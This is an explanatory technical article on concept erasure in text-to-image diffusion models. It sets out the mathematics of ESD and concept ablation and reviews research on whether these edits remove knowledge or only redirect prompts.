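# Does concept erasure remove knowledge from diffusion models or only steer around it?

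## What is concept erasure, and how does an image generator use a prompt?

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The chosen concept, called the target concept, may be an object (such as a church), a painter's style, a particular person, or something as broad as nudity. The edit changes the original model's weights, and the result is called an erased model. If churches have been successfully erased, the prompt "a photo of a church" produces a competent picture of something else.

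What happened inside the model is less clear. The edit may have destroyed its ability to represent churches, or it may have only broken the link between the word and the pictures, in which case the ability could still be triggered by some other input. Both would give the same output for that prompt because of the way a diffusion model uses text.

### The task and its motives

Two papers from March 2023 set the pattern for the field. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced the method ESD, and *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman et al., 2023) introduced concept ablation. A third much-studied method, UCE, followed later that year.

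Their motives were practical, because Stable Diffusion, the open model on which most of this research runs, had learned things its developers did not want it to learn from images scraped from the web. When Gandikota and colleagues ran version 1.4 on 4,703 user prompts known to produce inappropriate images (the I2P benchmark), a nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 of the results. Artists objected that the model could imitate their styles. In a small study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. Kumari and colleagues were also concerned about personal photos and memorised training images, and they hold that every creator should have the right to opt out of a large model at any time.

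Developers rarely meet such requests by retraining on filtered data, since a single training run of the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. A filter on the outputs is easy to add, and the first Stable Diffusion came with one, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch it off. Editing the weights seemed to solve this problem. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Kumari and colleagues made the narrower claim that their method stops the model from generating target concepts "given its text condition". Much of the later debate is about whether a model that no longer generates a concept from its text prompt can still be made to generate it in other ways.

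*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) defines the goal of concept erasure as preventing a model from producing an image typical of the target concept when the prompt includes that concept. A model could meet this goal with all its knowledge intact, so the definition doesn't settle whether erasure removes knowledge. The survey even includes methods that intervene only during sampling and leave the weights unchanged, so they remove nothing from the model.

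### How a diffusion model makes an image

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises from 1 to $T$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. At that level the image is multiplied by about 0.006, so $x_T$ is effectively noise.

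A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then receives the noisy image and the level $t$ and has to guess the noise. Training minimises the mean squared error of the guess, the denoising loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

With the right weights on the noise levels, this loss becomes a bound on the likelihood that the model assigns to the training images. Developers normally use the unweighted version, which is simpler and gives better pictures.

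It is not obvious why a network that guesses noise should be able to generate anything. The link is a quantity called the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. At any noisy image, the score points in the direction in which a small change would make that image more probable. For a single training image the noisy versions form a Gaussian cloud, and the score at a point of the cloud is exactly $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The network cannot tell which training image it is looking at. Its best guess under squared error is therefore the average of $\epsilon$ over all the images that could have produced $x_t$, and this average gives the score of the whole data set:

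$$\text{score}\;\approx\;-\,\frac{\text{predicted noise}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The noise prediction encodes which images are likely under the model. If the model assigns reasonable probability to images of churches, removing the predicted noise from a noisy image of a church moves it towards a clean one.

Generation runs the process in reverse. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one step until it reaches $x_0$:

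$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor by which $\bar\alpha$ shrinks at level $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a little fresh noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise. Later samplers need only about 50 steps. Some of them add no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the final image.

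### How the text gets in

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that maps an image to a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that maps the latent back to an image. The diffusion model works on latents, written $z_t$ when noisy, and the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a 512 × 512 colour image becomes a 64 × 64 array with four channels, 48 times fewer numbers.

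The prompt goes through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes this encoder from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, and keeps it fixed. Its output is a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors influence the picture through the cross-attention layers of the denoising network, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

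where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the noisy latent, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned. Every location in the image has a query, a row of $Q$. Every token has a key and a value. The softmax turns the match between a location's query and each key into a weight, and the location receives the weighted sum of the values. A patch that is turning into a steeple can in this way draw heavily on the vector for "church".

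The prompt's text enters the image generator only through the cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues call the weights of these layers a "gateway to the prompt" and compare two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt included that word. The self-attention layers, in which parts of the image exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. Editing the cross-attention weights can therefore leave much of what the model uses to draw cars unchanged.

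### Guidance and the null prompt

A network that is only given the prompt tends to follow it too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which is central to the dispute over erasure. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) made this possible by occasionally dropping the condition during training, so that the network also learns to denoise without it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained without captions on 10% of the examples in its last stage. The null prompt replaces the missing caption, and for this kind of model it is the CLIP encoding of the empty string (*DiG-IN*, 2023).

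The same network can now give two noise predictions for the same noisy latent, one with the prompt $c$ and one with the null prompt $\varnothing$. Guided sampling computes both at every step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the guidance scale, not a noise-schedule parameter. Ho and Salimans write it as $1+w$. At $\alpha = 1$, the null prediction cancels and only the prompted one remains. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, which gives 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the null one.

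Because each prediction estimates a score, the bracket can be read as an estimate of the direction in which the label $c$ becomes more probable for this image, as if the model contained a classifier. Ho and Salimans warn against taking this literally, since the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier. The bracket still has a large effect on the images. On small ImageNet images, raising $w$ from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, from 53.7 to 260.2. The images also became less varied: the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 1.8 to 26.2.

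Suppose an edit makes the prompted prediction for "church" equal to the null prediction and changes nothing else. The term in brackets is then zero, so the guidance scale has no effect and the sampler draws what it would have drawn with no prompt. The null prediction still models all the training images, including churches, and gives church images the same probability as before. A different edit might lower the probability of church images with any prompt or none, which would also require changing the null prediction near those images. After either edit, a user who types "church" won't see one except by chance.

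An edit aimed at one of the two predictions can also change the other, because both use the same weights and the null prompt passes through the same cross-attention layers as any other text. The size of this effect needs to be measured for each method.

### How researchers check an erasure

Researchers usually test erasure by examining only the model's outputs. Gandikota and colleagues made ten versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one of ten object classes erased. They generated 500 images per class by naming the class in the prompt, then ran a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the images. On average, it recognised the target class in 78.2% of the original model's images and 12.6% of the erased models' images. For the nine classes each model was meant to keep, average recognition fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely by class. Erasing "French horn" cut its recognition from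 99.6% to 0.4%, but also cut recognition of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" cut its recognition only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and some images still showed church buildings, but without crosses.

Kumari and colleagues used CLIP instead of a trained classifier. The CLIP score measures how similar an image is to a piece of text, here the name of the target concept. They also used CLIP to classify each image as either the target concept or the anchor concept, which is what the model should produce instead after erasure. For Grumpy Cat, the anchor might be an ordinary cat. They repeated both measurements on neighbouring concepts, such as other cat breeds. Many papers also test the model on everyday captions from the COCO data set. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that this test reflects general usability and can miss damage to concepts close to the target, such as "camera"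 when "gun" is erased.

A check on other content is necessary because a model too damaged to generate images properly would also fail to produce churches. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which the SAeUron method reached a perfect erasure rate, but the CLIP score for general image generation fell from 25.75 to 14.07.

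*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that early evaluations of concept erasure often used a handful of direct prompts, and according to *EMMA* (2025), most benchmarks cover fewer than 80 concepts. Most studies use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that was still the default in *AEGIS* (2026). Tests on newer architectures are less common, but *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, includes Stable Diffusion 3. That model processes text and image tokens together in joint attention layers, so findings about how a prompt influences the image through cross-attention may not apply to it.

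The standard test is poor at distinguishing erasure methods, even on the familiar Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from that model. When they prompted for the target concept by name, the classifier found it in at most 4.4% of the images for every method. By this measure all seven work, although they edit the model in different ways. The CLIP score ranked the methods differently. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to denoise the concept's images badly, had the second-lowest recognition rate (0.6%) but the highest remaining similarity to the concept's name.

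Given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk", a diffusion model tends to return a coherent picture, because the sampler removes predicted noise at every step whatever the text, and the predictions lead it to some plausible image. A coherent but unrelated picture therefore does not show that the model has lost a concept. The original model can draw churches, but it does not draw one for "asdf hjasfk" except by accident. Lu and colleagues observe that people nonetheless accept such a picture as proof of erasure, because the erased model responds to "church" as it would to a word it had never learned.

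## What do "avoidance" and "destruction" claim, and how do their predictions differ?

Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of edit that would stop a model from drawing churches on request. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the guidance from the word "church", so the sampler produces a different image. In destruction-based removal, the edit leaves that guidance intact but makes images of churches improbable under the model itself. The prompt still guides the sampler towards a church, but the result is something similar instead.

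Lu and colleagues made their definition of destruction more precise between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the May 2025 preprint, they wrote of "reducing the likelihood of generating the target concept". Avoidance also does this when the prompt is "church". In the final version, for NeurIPS 2025, they wrote "reducing the unconditional likelihood" and added "potentially removing it entirely". The unconditional likelihood is the one the model assigns under the null prompt, so the two accounts now differ on something that prompting for the concept cannot reveal.

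### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the images a model draws with the null prompt are churches, and that the prompt "church" raises this to 98%. (The 10% is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) Bayes' rule separates what the prompt $c$ contributes from what the model finds likely anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{church}\mid c)}{P(\text{other}\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid \text{church})}{P(c\mid \text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{church})}{P(\text{other})}$$

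The odds of a church are 10 to 90 (1/9) without a prompt and 98 to 2 (49) with the prompt, so the prompt multiplies the odds by 441. Avoidance lowers this multiplier, while destruction lowers the odds without a prompt.

| Model | Churches with the null prompt | Multiplier | Churches with the prompt "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 441 | 98% |
| Avoidance, prompt has no effect | 10% | 1 | 10% |
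| Avoidance, prompt leads elsewhere | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Churches 100 times rarer | 0.1% | 441 | 31% |
| Near-complete destruction | 0.0001% | 441 | 0.04% |

The standard test measures only the last column. An edit can score very well on it without making churches any rarer in unprompted images, while an edit that makes them a hundred times rarer scores badly, because the intact prompt still produces churches in almost a third of the images. To get below 1% by destruction alone, the edit would have to reduce the unprompted share to about one image in 44,000.

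Real erased models may not follow this arithmetic. *Set You Straight*, a 2025 paper on steering denoising trajectories, notes that after fine-tuning the predicted score no longer gives the true direction of increasing likelihood. The prompted and null predictions therefore need not fit together as Bayes' rule requires. Classifier-free guidance also exaggerates the prompt's effect. The figures are only an illustration, but separating the two factors is enough to derive different predictions for avoidance and destruction.

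### What each account predicts

Given the null prompt, a model edited to erase churches should generate them as often as before if the edit works by avoidance, and almost never if it works by destruction. This is the most direct difference between the two predictions, but it is hard to measure. If Grumpy Cat appears in one unprompted image in a million, a few thousand samples will probably contain none even before erasure. Researchers therefore use probes, which test an erased model for retained knowledge. Most probes make the concept more likely to appear without using its name.

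One such route is to give the erased model part of a picture. For example, it could fill in a photograph of a churchyard where the building is masked out except for the tip of the steeple. The visible part makes a church likely whatever the prompt. Under avoidance, the model should complete the church, at least if the prompt doesn't actively push against it, while under destruction it should fill the gap with something else or fill it badly. The same reasoning applies when the original model carries out the first few denoising steps and the erased model finishes the image. Neither test fully separates the two claims, because churches share walls and roofs with other buildings, and a model without any knowledge of churches might still continue a stone wall convincingly.

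Changes to the sampling procedure should matter too. If the region of church images is still there and the prompted path only goes around it, extra noise at each step may push the path into the region, where the model's predictions lead to a clean church. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof of this in their preprint. They assume that for some noisy latents of the concept, the erased model's noise prediction still contains a weak signal of it, and conclude that sampling with added noise has a nonzero probability of producing the concept. This assumption presupposes the retained knowledge that the probe is meant to detect, and a nonzero probability may still be negligible. But if added noise often brings churches back, complete destruction is unlikely.

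A tester can also supply the missing guidance with a separate classifier, which Lu and colleagues train on noisy latents to recognise the concept. In the worked example, combining the null prompt with a classifier that multiplies the concept's odds by 441 would restore the 98% under avoidance, but would give only 0.04% after near-complete destruction.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) considers what happens when someone trains the erased model further. A little more training could recover the concept if its representations are dormant but intact, but could not practicably do so if erasure were irreversible and left no usable traces. After destruction, a model with "church" erased should need about as many church pictures to learn what a church looks like as a model trained from scratch on data without churches. After avoidance, it should need far fewer, and training on unrelated pictures might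 even undo the edit by accident.

Destruction also predicts that the replacement images should be consistent and close to the target. In the worked example, 2% of the original model's responses to "church" are not churches. If most of these are castles, an edit that removes the churches and changes nothing else, including the effect of the prompt, will leave castles as most of the output. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, calls such a replacement a "memory sink". It reports that the sinks existed before the erasure, because the researchers could find text embeddings with which the original model produced the same kind of image. That is a weak test, since the original model can draw a great many things if someone searches for the right embedding.

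Avoidance predicts varied replacements if the prompt stops working, because the model then generates whatever it would have generated without a prompt. But some methods direct the prompt to an anchor concept, and their replacements will also be consistent and close to the target, even though the methods destroy no knowledge. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can yield consistent alternatives.

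Destruction should harm related concepts more than avoidance does. In purely arithmetical terms, removing churches leaves the proportion of castles to barns unchanged. The damage comes from shared weights, because a network that draws churches and castles with the same features for towers and stonework can hardly lose one without harming the other. In 2023, Kumari and colleagues first tried maximising the training loss on images of the target concept, which made closely related concepts worse. *Beyond Text Prompts* describes a similar risk for methods that learn from reference images, which may suppress unrelated things that share a shape or a pose with the target.

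### Who claims removal, and who doubts it

The first papers already claimed that editing the weights removes a concept. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes concepts "permanently" and makes the weights safe to distribute, in contrast to filters and sampling-time guidance, which a user can switch off. An avoidance edit is also permanent in that sense, because a user can't switch it off. They also said they were not trying to simulate the absence of particular training images, so they did not promise a model equivalent to one never trained on those images.

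"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" presents two variants of its method, ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and the paper recommends it when the erasure should depend on the prompt, as with a named artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, and the paper recommends it for nudity, which should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions it. When Van Gogh's style was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in many other artists' styles, while ESD-x barely affected those pictures.

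Kumari and colleagues' narrower claim describes avoidance, because it covers only what the model produces from a text prompt. But they also wrote that, unlike work that modifies only the sampling, they aim "to ablate the concept from the model weights".

Doubts followed within months, in August 2023, when *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues) showed that erased models produced the supposedly missing concepts again when given newly learned word embeddings. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky and colleagues, 2025) found that erased models could still generate high-quality images of the target from certain starting noise, and that this noise was as likely as the noise behind ordinary images. *TINA+* (2026) argues more generally that most methods find or cut the mapping from text to image and do not address the underlying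 visual knowledge. It includes later methods that defend against adversarial prompts, since these usually protect the same mapping.

HiRM, introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), fits the sceptics' description by design. It edits only the early layers of the text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged, so putting the original encoder back restores the original model. The edited encoder also works with a different image generator, Flux. The paper still reports that HiRM is robust to adversarial prompts, so such robustness alone cannot show that an edit destroyed anything in the image generator.

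Designers of erasure methods now make the sceptics' point too. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a "fundamental gap" between redirecting the mapping from text to image and truly removing visual knowledge. It therefore also redirects the visual trajectories, towards edited versions of the images that lack the concept. In tests on styles, celebrities and nudity, none of seven attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time. The paper still describes this as redirection, though it no longer depends only on the words.

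Lu and colleagues include Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who helped create ESD, and Minh Pham, Niv Cohen and Chinmay Hegde, who worked on the 2023 paper that circumvented it. They classify UCE and both variants of ESD as avoidance. Gradient ascent is their clearest example of destruction. They class ESD-u as avoidance even though its inventors designed it to work independently of the prompt. An edit can change layers outside cross-attention, and affect other styles, without destroying the concept.

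The workshop paper presents the division as a "fundamental dichotomy", but in the longer preprint Lu and colleagues write that it "is not absolute", because some methods behave like destruction on one probe and like avoidance on another. Task Vector, for instance, fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the concept and then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. It resists optimised prompts well, but still fills in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when the rest of the painting is visible. On the project page for the final version, Lu and colleagues judge that most existing techniques rely on avoidance.

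### Possibilities in between

An edit may change both factors in the worked example. If it cuts the unprompted share of churches from 10% to 1% and the multiplier from 441 to 0.1, the prompt "church" yields about 0.1% churches. Pure avoidance gave the same figure in the third row of the table, but this edit also removed nine tenths of the unprompted churches.

The loss may also be uneven. A model might forget steeples and crosses but keep naves and stained glass, or keep the general form of a church in features too weak to guide an image from the start. Those features might still be enough to complete a half-finished church. Lu and colleagues assume that a weak signal remains, which would be a case like this. One ESD model drew church buildings without crosses, which may be another.

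A bypassed pathway is a harder case for the definition of destruction, because a model with a low unconditional likelihood of generating a concept can still retain much of its knowledge of that concept. The early layers of an erased model might still detect churches, and the later layers might use this to steer every noisy church towards something else, even with the null prompt. Churches would then be improbable whatever the text, which meets the final definition of destruction. But the model would be using its knowledge of churches to avoid them, and a small change to the later layers could bring them back.

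### Whether suppression is enough

The difference between avoidance and destruction may not matter for some purposes. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can enter prompts but can't change the weights or the sampling procedure. Suppose an artist wants the service to stop imitating their style when a customer types their name. Cutting the link between the name and the style is enough to do this, and is likely to harm other styles less than a deeper edit would. However, prompts that evoke the style without using the name could still produce it.

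Nudity is harder to prevent, even when users aren't trying to get around the edit, because a model may produce it in response to prompts that never mention it. This is why Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u for nudity. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can supply partial images, change the sampler or continue the training. Suppression protects only against users who don't try these things, so whether the weights are safe to distribute depends on what the edit left in them.

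## What are ESD and concept ablation trained to do?

ESD and concept ablation both fine-tune the original model until its noise prediction for the target concept's name matches a substitute. ESD uses a substitute that points away from the concept, while concept ablation uses the prediction for an anchor concept. Neither training loss constrains the erased model's prediction for the null prompt, although ESD's stated goal concerns the images a model generates without a prompt.

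### The distribution ESD aims for

Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution of images that they want the erased model to have. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model draws image $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ the probability that the prompt $c$, such as "church", describes that image. The goal is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

An image becomes less likely the better it fits the prompt. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of this effect, and its standard setting is 1.

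Suppose a model draws only churches, barns and dogs. With $\eta = 1$, the goal works out as follows:

| | Church | Barn | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a prompt, $p(x)$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fit of the word "church", $p(c\mid x)$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| First row divided by second | 0.11 | 2 | 70 |
| Target share | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.971 |

Churches fall from 10% of the images to about 0.15%. Barns also fall, from 20% to 2.8%, because "church" fits a barn ten times better than it fits a dog. Deleting the churches and rescaling the rest would give 22% barns and 78% dogs. ESD's goal goes further by favouring the images least related to the word. With $\eta = 3$, barns would make up about 0.03%.

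Erasing a concept also makes real models worse at drawing other things. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with $\eta = 1$, they removed 83% of the nudity cases, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. With $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and with $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%.

### From the goal to the loss

A diffusion model does not store $p(c\mid x)$, but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that the model does estimate:

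$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

Substitute this into the goal, take the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image. The factor $p(c)$ disappears because it is the same for every image:

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log p(x)-\eta\,\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction that classifier-free guidance follows to make an image fit the prompt, here with a minus sign. At a given noise level, each of these scores is a noise prediction times the same negative constant. Gandikota and colleagues therefore swap scores for noise predictions and obtain a target that they can compute from the original model, whose frozen weights are $\theta^*$:

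$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is twice the null prediction minus the prompted one. To see what the bracketed term contains, they multiplied it by ten and ran it through the decoder that turns latents into pixels. The pictures showed recognisable traits of the prompted style or object.

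The ESD loss trains the new weights $\theta$ to reproduce this target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

The goal describes $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, a distribution without a prompt, so a loss derived from it would train the null prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$. The actual loss instead trains $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$, the prediction for the prompt "church", and the paper does not derive this change.

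In the three-class example, the prompt "church" in the original model multiplies the odds of a church by 30, so 77% of the images are churches. An edit that meets the loss and changes nothing else makes the prompt multiply those odds by 0.014 instead. The last row of the table then describes the images for "church". This is avoidance, because the null prompt still yields 10% churches.

The same conclusion follows from the guidance formula. Suppose the training succeeds perfectly and leaves the null prediction alone. Sampling the erased model with guidance scale $\alpha$ and the prompt "church" then uses

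$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\alpha\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the noise prediction the original model would use with a guidance scale of $-\alpha\eta$, or $-7.5$ at the common settings. Given the same starting noise and a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the erased model and the original model at this guidance scale would produce the same picture. The original model has lost no knowledge, so an erased model that never produces a church for "church" need not have lost any either. Kim and Qi's survey says that ESD's matching of noise predictions ensures that erased concepts remain "irrecoverable", but nothing in the loss ensures this.

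### How ESD trains, and which layers it changes

ESD needs no pictures, only the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues repeat these steps 1,000 times, with one image each time:

1. Choose a random point in the denoising process. Start from fresh noise and run the model in training, with the prompt "church", up to that point. The result is the noisy latent $z_t$.
2. Run the frozen original model on $z_t$ twice, once with "church" and once with the null prompt, and combine the two predictions into the target.
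3. Run the model in training on the same $z_t$ with "church", and adjust its weights to bring its prediction closer to the target.

ESD-x and ESD-u share this training loop and loss, and differ only in which layers they adjust. ESD-x adjusts the cross-attention layers and ESD-u adjusts the others, although in Gandikota and colleagues' code ESD-u also skips the final output layers and those that process the noise level. Any wider effect of ESD-u must come from this choice of layers, because its loss concerns only the prompted prediction.

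ESD-u's loss doesn't determine whether erasing "church" also affects other prompts. The layers it tunes receive no text directly, so they can change the prediction for "church" only by processing image features differently, and many of those features also occur under other prompts. But the cross-attention layers between them leave traces of the prompt in the features, and ESD-u could learn to react to those traces and leave church images unchanged when the word is absent. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) says that ESD-u tunes "unconditional" layers for "global concept erasure", but these layers are unconditional only in that they don't read the prompt directly, so tuning them need not remove the concept from the model's unconditional distribution.

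In practice, some of the effect reaches other prompts. On the I2P prompts, many of which don't mention nudity, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. With $\eta = 3$, the share of images flagged as inappropriate in the benchmark's sexual category fell from 35% to 12% with ESD-u and to 23% with ESD-x. But these prompts still steer the original model towards such images, so the results don't show what either version would draw with the null prompt. ESD-x did well at the narrower task of removing a named artist's style. In the study with 13 raters, its images received an average rating of 1.12, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model's.

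ESD is much weaker on at least one newer model. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1 Schnell, which predicts a velocity from noise towards image instead of the noise itself. On the same benchmark, detections of exposed body parts fell by only 30%, from 602 to 419, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues sampled with a guidance scale of 1. By the formula above, even a perfect ESD edit would then push away from nudity with a strength of 1 instead of 7.5. The models' architectures also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

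### Concept ablation as matching two distributions

In Kumari and colleagues' method, the user supplies an anchor prompt $a$, such as "a cute little cat", for the target prompt $c$, "a cute little Grumpy Cat". Training then makes the edited model's distribution for $c$ match the original model's distribution for $a$:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(z_{0:T}\mid a)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid c)\big)$$

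The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each sample's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here each sample is a whole denoising trajectory, from the starting noise $z_T$ to the finished latent $z_0$.

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so the logarithm turns the divergence into a sum with one term per step. The starting noise has the same distribution in both cases and cancels. Each remaining term compares two Gaussians with the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, and their divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The means depend on the model only through its noise prediction. With the usual sampling step, the result is

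$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid a)}\left[\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,a)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big\|^2\right]$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ belong to the noise schedule. Matching the images for two prompts has become a matter of matching two noise predictions.

To use this formula directly, Kumari and colleagues would have to sample trajectories during training and keep a second copy of the network. They avoid both. They generate 1,000 images from 200 anchor prompts in advance, add noise to them, and take the anchor prediction from the model in training. This gives the model-based loss:

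$$L_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $w_t$ replaces the fraction above. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the anchor prediction as a fixed target, so each update is meant to move the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the one for "cat", not the reverse. The anchor prediction can still drift, because the two prompts share the model's weights and the word "cat". When this is a risk, concept ablation adds the ordinary denoising loss on anchor images with their own captions.

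The noise-based variant is simpler. It pairs an image of an ordinary cat with the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat" and continues the usual training:

$$L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average noise over all the cat images that could have produced $z_t$, which is roughly what the original model already predicts for "cat". So the two variants have nearly the same ideal solution, but the noise-based one has to learn it from single random draws, which may be why it is slower. Kumari and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, compared with 100 for the model-based variant, and still found it no better. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a reproduction of their work, also found that it converged more slowly and at best matched the model-based variant.

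These losses can be satisfied with little change inside the image generator. One concept ablation experiment trained only the text embedding and left every weight of the denoising network unchanged, so that network cannot have lost any knowledge of Grumpy Cat. By the CLIP measures, this version erased the target concepts about as well as, or better than, training the cross-attention layers, although a slightly misspelt name could bring the concept back.

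They also erased a combination, "kids with guns", aiming to change only the model's response to that phrase while keeping its ability to draw kids and guns separately. They used "kids" as the anchor and also trained the model on separate pictures of kids and of guns. The generated images' CLIP similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" stayed almost the same.

Newer methods still use both approaches as templates. For example, *GEM* (2026) reformulates anchor matching and negative guidance for rectified-flow models, which predict velocities. It presents them as two ways for an edited model to learn from a frozen original.

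### Which noisy images the training visits

A loss directly controls the network only on the inputs that occur during training. Any effect elsewhere is spillover, a side effect of changing shared weights. The losses differ considerably here:

| Loss | Prediction it trains | What the prediction has to match | Noisy images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Target prompt | Null prediction pushed away from the target | The edited model's own images for the target prompt |
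| Model-based ablation | Target prompt | Current prediction for the anchor | Anchor images with added noise |
| Noise-based ablation | Target prompt | The noise that was added | Anchor images with added noise |
| Reverse-KL ablation | Target prompt | Current prediction for the anchor | Target images with added noise |

The last column matters little at high noise levels, because images of a church and a barn look almost the same there. At low noise levels the images look very different, so training on one may not affect the other.

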